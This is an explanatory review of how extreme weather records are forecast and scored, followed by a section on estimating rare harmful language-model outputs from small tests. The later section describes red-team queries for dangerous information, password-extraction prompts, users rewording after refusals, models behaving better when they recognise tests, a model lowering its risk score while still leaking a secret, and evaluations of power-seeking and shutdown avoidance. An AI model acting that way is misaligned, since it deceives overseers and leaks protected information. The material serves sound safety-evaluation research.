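Most new records exceed the old one only slightly, so Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how forecast performance changed as the threshold moved further beyond the record. They expressed that distance in local standard deviations of the month's highest value from year to year. They compared four AI ensembles (FGN, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a reduced version of GenCast) with the physics-based ensemble on a coarse grid for 2022, defining records relative to 1979–2021.

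For forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better when the threshold was the old heat record, and 55–62% better when it was two standard deviations beyond the record. At ten days the advantage was smaller, but it also grew with the higher threshold, from 2–10% to 26–46%. If the AI models had an implicit ceiling, we would expect their advantage to shrink as the threshold rose.

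However, only 28 of the year's 5,129 record-breaking heat cases exceeded the more extreme threshold. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The score also includes all the days without such an event, and most of the gain at this threshold came from those days. The physics-based ensemble forecast these extreme events 8.3 times as often as they occurred, so an AI ensemble could improve on its score considerably just by giving these events a lower probability.

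On the 28 cases, FGN, ArchesWeatherGen and the reduced GenCast had larger losses above the threshold than the physics-based ensemble. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of FGN's gain in the two-day heat forecasts came from days without a record. For the other three AI ensembles, the share was 54% to 58%. Fewer false alarms are an improvement, but they are not evidence that a model can predict how intense unprecedented heat will be.

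The cold records provide better evidence of that. In two-day forecasts of the 203 cases at least two standard deviations beyond the record, all four AI ensembles had smaller losses than the physics-based ensemble. FGN's average loss was 0.38 °C, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74 °C.

For wind, three AI ensembles did 16% to 19% better than the physics-based one at the record threshold two days ahead, but the reduced GenCast did 29% worse. At ten days and two standard deviations beyond the record, FGN and U-Cast did about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. FGN forecast more than five times as many wind extremes as occurred there, so its problem was not a limit on how extreme its forecasts could be. ArchesWeatherGen was the only AI ensemble that did better than the physics-based one for wind at every margin and lead time.

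### Which data set counts as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature of every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with an estimate of the weather, usually ERA5 or the HRES analysis, from which HRES starts its forecasts. The two often disagree about records. Using the same thresholds for both, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

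Zhang and colleagues followed common practice: they checked forecasts from the AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and forecasts from HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the same four models' forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid and checked each model against both data sets. The table gives typical errors in forecasts made two days ahead, for records found in ERA5.

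| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

Both heat columns use the same forecasts for the same days, so HRES moves from last place to first only because the data set used as truth changes. HRES's temperature error over all days also falls, from 1.60 °C to 0.96 °C, so the effect is not limited to extremes. For wind records, HRES has the smallest error against either data set.

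The ensemble results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analysis as their main standard, and the two AI ensembles had been further trained on it. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI ensembles for heat records three days ahead, but a worse one at three and a half days. In forecasts for 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5, but was the worst of the models when scored against the HRES analysis.

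Van Velthoven and colleagues judged the forecasts mainly against ERA5, the only dataset on which three of the four AI ensembles had trained. Against the HRES analysis, those three generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat records as a whole, but mostly did better on records broken by wider margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that the AI ensembles' growing advantage on heat records may partly reflect a mismatch between ERA5's climate and that of the physics-based model.

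Measurements from weather stations are a more neutral standard, although both analyses use them. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 stations. FGN's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times. The AI ensembles therefore probably have a real advantage for record heat, but it is smaller than the comparison with the HRES analysis suggests.

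### What remains of the original claim

Biegert and colleagues used a common standard of truth and confirmed Zhang and colleagues' finding that single-value AI models forecast too few records. For every 100 actual records, the AI models forecast 37 to 60 heat records, 10 to 48 cold records and 15 to 27 wind records. Anyone who looks for records on such a model's map will miss most of them. Zhang and colleagues' result for the intensity of wind records also held up against both analyses.

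The explanation for this is much less certain. Even a perfect mean forecast would underpredict records, and the error would grow with the margin by which the old record was broken. The better evidence for a weakness in the AI models was that HRES had a smaller error when both models forecast a record. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated this check for heat, HRES again did better when measured against its own analysis, but the AI models did better when measured against ERA5. Contrary to expectation, AI ensembles have so far not shown the same problem for heat and cold, at least relative to the physics-based ensemble, though they partly show it for wind.

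These studies don't test extrapolation very strictly, because they define records for one place and one calendar month. A January record may be far below an ordinary July temperature in the same town, and like Dubai's rain, it may have precedents elsewhere in the training data. GraphCast's 2020 forecasts also came from a version trained on data up to 2019, so a value that broke the 1979–2017 record may have had a more recent local precedent. FourCastNet failed a harder test, the removal experiments with tropical cyclones.

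Engelke's statement that physics-based models remain indispensable still holds in one respect, because most AI models, including the ensembles in these studies, start from an analysis that a physics-based system produces. But for forecasts of record heat up to five days ahead, recent evidence favours the AI ensembles over the physics-based one.

### What a warning service needs

A warning service has to weigh missed events against false alarms according to how much harm each does. In Biegert and colleagues' results, HRES had 47 misses and 99 false alarms per 100 heat records, and Aurora had 73 and 11. If a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, HRES is the better choice, and below that Aurora is. Neither the outcome-weighted nor the threshold-weighted error reflects this ratio. The outcome-weighted error ignores false alarms, and the threshold-weighted error penalises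 them more than misses of the same size, although for most dangerous weather misses should be penalised more.

This calculation assumes that a service warns of a record only when its model forecasts one. A service that used Aurora could also warn whenever the forecast came within a degree or so of the record, which would reduce the misses but add false alarms. With a probability forecast, the service can use an exact rule, which is to warn when the probability of the event exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the loss from a false alarm and L is the loss from a miss. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. In the Thursday example, the service should therefore warn of temperatures above 40 °C, because their probability is 16%, even though the best single forecast is 38 °C.

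Local detail matters too. Van Velthoven and colleagues' grid cells are about 170 km wide at the equator, and their data contain temperatures and average winds at two fixed times a day, so they don't include the afternoon peak in a particular town or the gusts that bring down trees. At the stations in Wessel and colleagues' study, about half of the heat records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. A service that relied on any of these ensembles without local corrections would often underestimate record heat.

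### Calibration in the tail

The warning rule works only if the stated probabilities are right for extreme events. Calibration over all days doesn't guarantee this, since ordinary days dominate the average. Allen and colleagues therefore defined tail calibration in 2025, as Wessel and colleagues explain, by two conditions. First, the outcome must exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply on average:

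P(Y ≥ t) = E[1 − F(t)].

Second, when the outcome exceeds the threshold, the size of the excess must agree with the forecast. If the forecasts give a 10% chance that a new record will exceed the old one by more than 3 degrees, about 10% of new records should do so.

Wessel and colleagues tested both conditions with forecasts three days ahead. For every 100 heat records that the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, 148 occurred. The figures were 97 for FGN, 94 to 96 for GenCast and 72 for the statistically corrected ensemble. The AI ensembles also forecast the sizes of the excesses closely. Van Velthoven and colleagues, by contrast, found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too many heat extremes at their most extreme threshold, judged against ERA5. Whether an ensemble over- or underforecasts extremes therefore depends on the threshold and the data set.

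A forecast can pass the test for frequency without being useful. If the chance of a record is 1% on most days and 40% during heatwaves, a forecaster who always gives the overall average passes but provides no warning of a heatwave. Predicting too many records in one region can also cancel out predicting too few in another. A proper score would penalise both faults, which is why Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend reporting scores and calibration together.

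### Tail properties that no score can measure

Brehmer and Strokorb showed in 2019 that, for tail properties such as the shape parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution, there is often no score that rewards forecasters for stating the true value.

A forecaster can get the better average score while being wrong about the tail of a distribution. Suppose that wind speeds have a tail with shape parameter 0, and that a forecaster who says 0 gets a better average score than one who says 0.5. Now let one day in a million come from a different distribution, with shape parameter 0.5. Far enough out, nearly all extremes come from this second distribution, so the true shape parameter of the mixture is 0.5. But one day in a million hardly changes the average score, so the forecaster who says 0 still scores better, despite now being wrong. This can happen with any score that has finite averages,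 if the second distribution is rare enough.

Scoring the forecast probability of exceeding a fixed threshold avoids this problem, because the Brier score is proper. But for rare events, the true probability scores only slightly better than one that is much too low. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 has an average Brier score only 0.08% worse than one who states the truth. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 20,000 independent forecasts, which would include around 20 events. A weather service that issues one forecast a day for one city would need more than 50 years to make that many.

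## Estimating rare language model behaviour from small tests

A weather service gets about one chance a day to observe a record in a given city, whereas users send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. With that many queries, a behaviour too rare to appear in any test can appear within hours of a model's release, even if the queries are of exactly the kinds the developer tested and no more extreme.

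Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 queries, drawn at random from the kind that users will send, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.3%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3%, but a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million queries. In general, n queries without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million would require about 3 million queries without a failure.

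Counting failures also discards information. A language model usually samples its answer at random, so a query that passes a single test may fail one time in 100 or one time in a billion, and both cases are counted as a pass. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

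### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences between queries to forecast failures that never occurred in the test. For each test query, it estimates the probability p that a random answer shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, p is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in that sentence, so one can measure a p of 10⁻¹² even if the model never produces the sentence.

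Let Q(n) be the level of p that one query in n exceeds. Q(100,000) is then roughly the risk of the riskiest query among 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries gives estimates only up to about Q(1,000), so the rest requires extrapolation. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which keeps the queries in the same order but has no upper or lower limit. They then assume that, for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is a straight line:

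log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They take the ten highest scores, pair the i-th highest of m scores with a share of about i/m, and fit the line by least squares. To forecast for n queries, they find the score ψ at which the line reaches log(1/n) and convert it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the top 1% query in a test of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% query has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a query ten times rarer scores 0.41 higher. The top 0.001% query is a hundred times rarer still, which gives it a score of −2.22 + 0.81 = −1.41 and a probability of about 1.7%. A developer whose riskiest test query failed about once in 10,000 attempts would therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one that fails about once in 60.

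With this transformation, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by two thirds, so p approaches 1 but never reaches it. A straight line through log p itself would have given the top 0.001% query a probability of 1 and rarer queries probabilities above 1.

Using a straight line means assuming that the scores have a generalized Pareto tail with a shape of 0. Jones and colleagues support this choice by analogy with how regularly language models' errors shrink during training. The table shows what the same two test results would imply if the shape were slightly different.

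| Shape γ of the scores | Top 0.01% query | Top 0.001% query | One query in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 17% | practically 100% |

Ten scores are far too few to tell these shapes apart, because the standard error of an estimated shape would be about 0.3. Fixing the shape at 0 makes the forecast more stable, but its accuracy then depends on that assumption.

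### Forecasts for models from 2024

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and on their base models, all from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics, all seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. In most tests, the behaviour was producing a single harmful sentence or a keyword within it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of the behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

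They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 log scale (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal forecasts. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit, which relies on the middle of the distribution and assumes a thinner tail.

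These results are encouraging, but some forecasts may have been far off. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 come from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average log error from 2.15 to 1.29. With 100 test queries, the method did no better than the log-normal fit, whose error was 2.10.

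The straight line's advantage over the log-normal fit was larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a given risk, such as a 50% chance of producing the keyword, when almost none in the test had exceeded it. The average log error was about 0.8 for the straight line and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the log-normal.

A third forecast concerned the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

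1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single query is risky. If 100,000 queries each have a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, this chance is 63%. When estimating it from 1,000 test queries, the straight-line method had an average log error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

Jones and colleagues also studied queries that were not attempts at misuse. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business uses to set up a model as an assistant, and gave the model two-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad answer under any prompt were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has made the bad answer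 more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 for their forecasts and 0.18 for the log-normal fit. Answers to such questions may also differ from what a model does in a real task.

The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked a forecast that extrapolates that far.

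### Measuring the risk of a single query

The probability that a model outputs one specific sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of harm, because the model can express the same harmful information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained the keyword. Their forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50% three quarters of the time. But sampling takes a lot of compute, and 100 answers are too few to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻⁸.

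Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They add a vector to the model's internal signals that makes harmful answers more likely, sample answers from this altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

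The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, as well as a second model to judge which answers are harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 can make a perfectly safe query appear to have a risk of 10⁻⁴.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The rewordings often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low when another user words the same request differently.

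They also used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the test was fairly easy, because nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups and the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the related problem of how often a model will output a particular token when it always chooses its most probable token and only the input is random. They used three small models and eight artificial input distributions, such as random sequences of English words, and found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method had about 65,000 runs to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, too few to observe most of these outputs even once.

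One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the token and then correcting for how unlikely those inputs are. Another group extrapolated from the model's internal signals. The best extrapolation method splits each signal into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 runs into 4.3 billion artificial cases. Its estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. If one input in 10,000 has an extreme first part and one in 10,000 has an extreme second part, the method estimates that one in 100 million has both, even if none of the 65,000 runs included such an input.

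Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but it can fail when inputs that produce the rare behaviour are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. We can still estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used

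p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted them using the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer would not have those probabilities. They propose a proper score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

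Parulekar and Liu also developed a new estimator that approaches the rare output through a series of levels, much like rare-event sampling in climate models. It did better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates the risk.

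These experiments are far from ordinary use. Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently, and a developer worried about a single output token could block it. Later methods deal with more realistic outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics to whole passages of text. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to compare models that are all more than 99.9% accurate, and finds that their failure rates differ by a factor of up to 2.4. Its estimates have a standard error of about 1% of the failure rate. For a model that fails 0.0254% of the time, reaching that precision by counting failures would require nearly 40 million queries.

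*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long answers to prompts assembled from another model's tokens. The method needs only a model's answers, so the study could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied substantially depending on which model supplied the tokens. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading these estimates as rates in actual use, since a failure rate always refers to a particular distribution of prompts.

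### A kind of query missing from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and user queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the forecast can be much too low. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual, risky kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million user queries will contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and extending the line through those scores gives no information about the unusual ones.

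Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such underestimates on real prompts. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. This may be because one model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, which probably made them more alike than real prompts.

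Forecast errors can grow further when the test and deployment prompts come from different distributions. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and scored prompts that tried to extract it. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained the others, so the typical error roughly doubled. They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have very different tails at a large enough number of queries.

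Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its tail is easier to extrapolate. They fine-tuned it to reduce the forecast error directly, which cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Both results are for the kinds of prompts used in training. They also caution that a model trained to lower its risk score may do so without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

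### When users adapt or usage changes

A developer can make the test more representative by drawing it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes anonymized conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next response. This gave informative estimates of how often the new model would misbehave after release. The Decoder reports that 92% of the method's predictions about whether error rates would rise or fall were correct.

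Replaying real conversations also helps when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. The same query then has a lower failure probability in the test than in use, which is a concept shift. Carroll found that models judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as they did real traffic. Replaying conversations still relies on counting failures, so, as Eshra and colleagues note, it loses precision for very rare ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

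Conversations with an older model can't show how users will use abilities that it lacked. Queries that use those abilities lie outside the support of the test data, so reweighting the data doesn't help.

Users who adapt cause a further problem because their queries are not independent draws. In the worked example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries produces a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, so it adds little to the total risk if one user sends it once. If someone discovers it and sends it 200 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 97%. That person may also reword the query after each refusal and keep the version that comes closest to getting a harmful answer, and so find riskier queries much faster than random sampling would.

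Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study adaptive users or changes in usage. They suggest continuing to score queries after release and updating the forecast as the highest scores rise. This would keep the forecast based on current queries and catch gradual changes in usage. It would give much less warning of a new attack that works on the first attempt, because earlier queries may all have had low scores.
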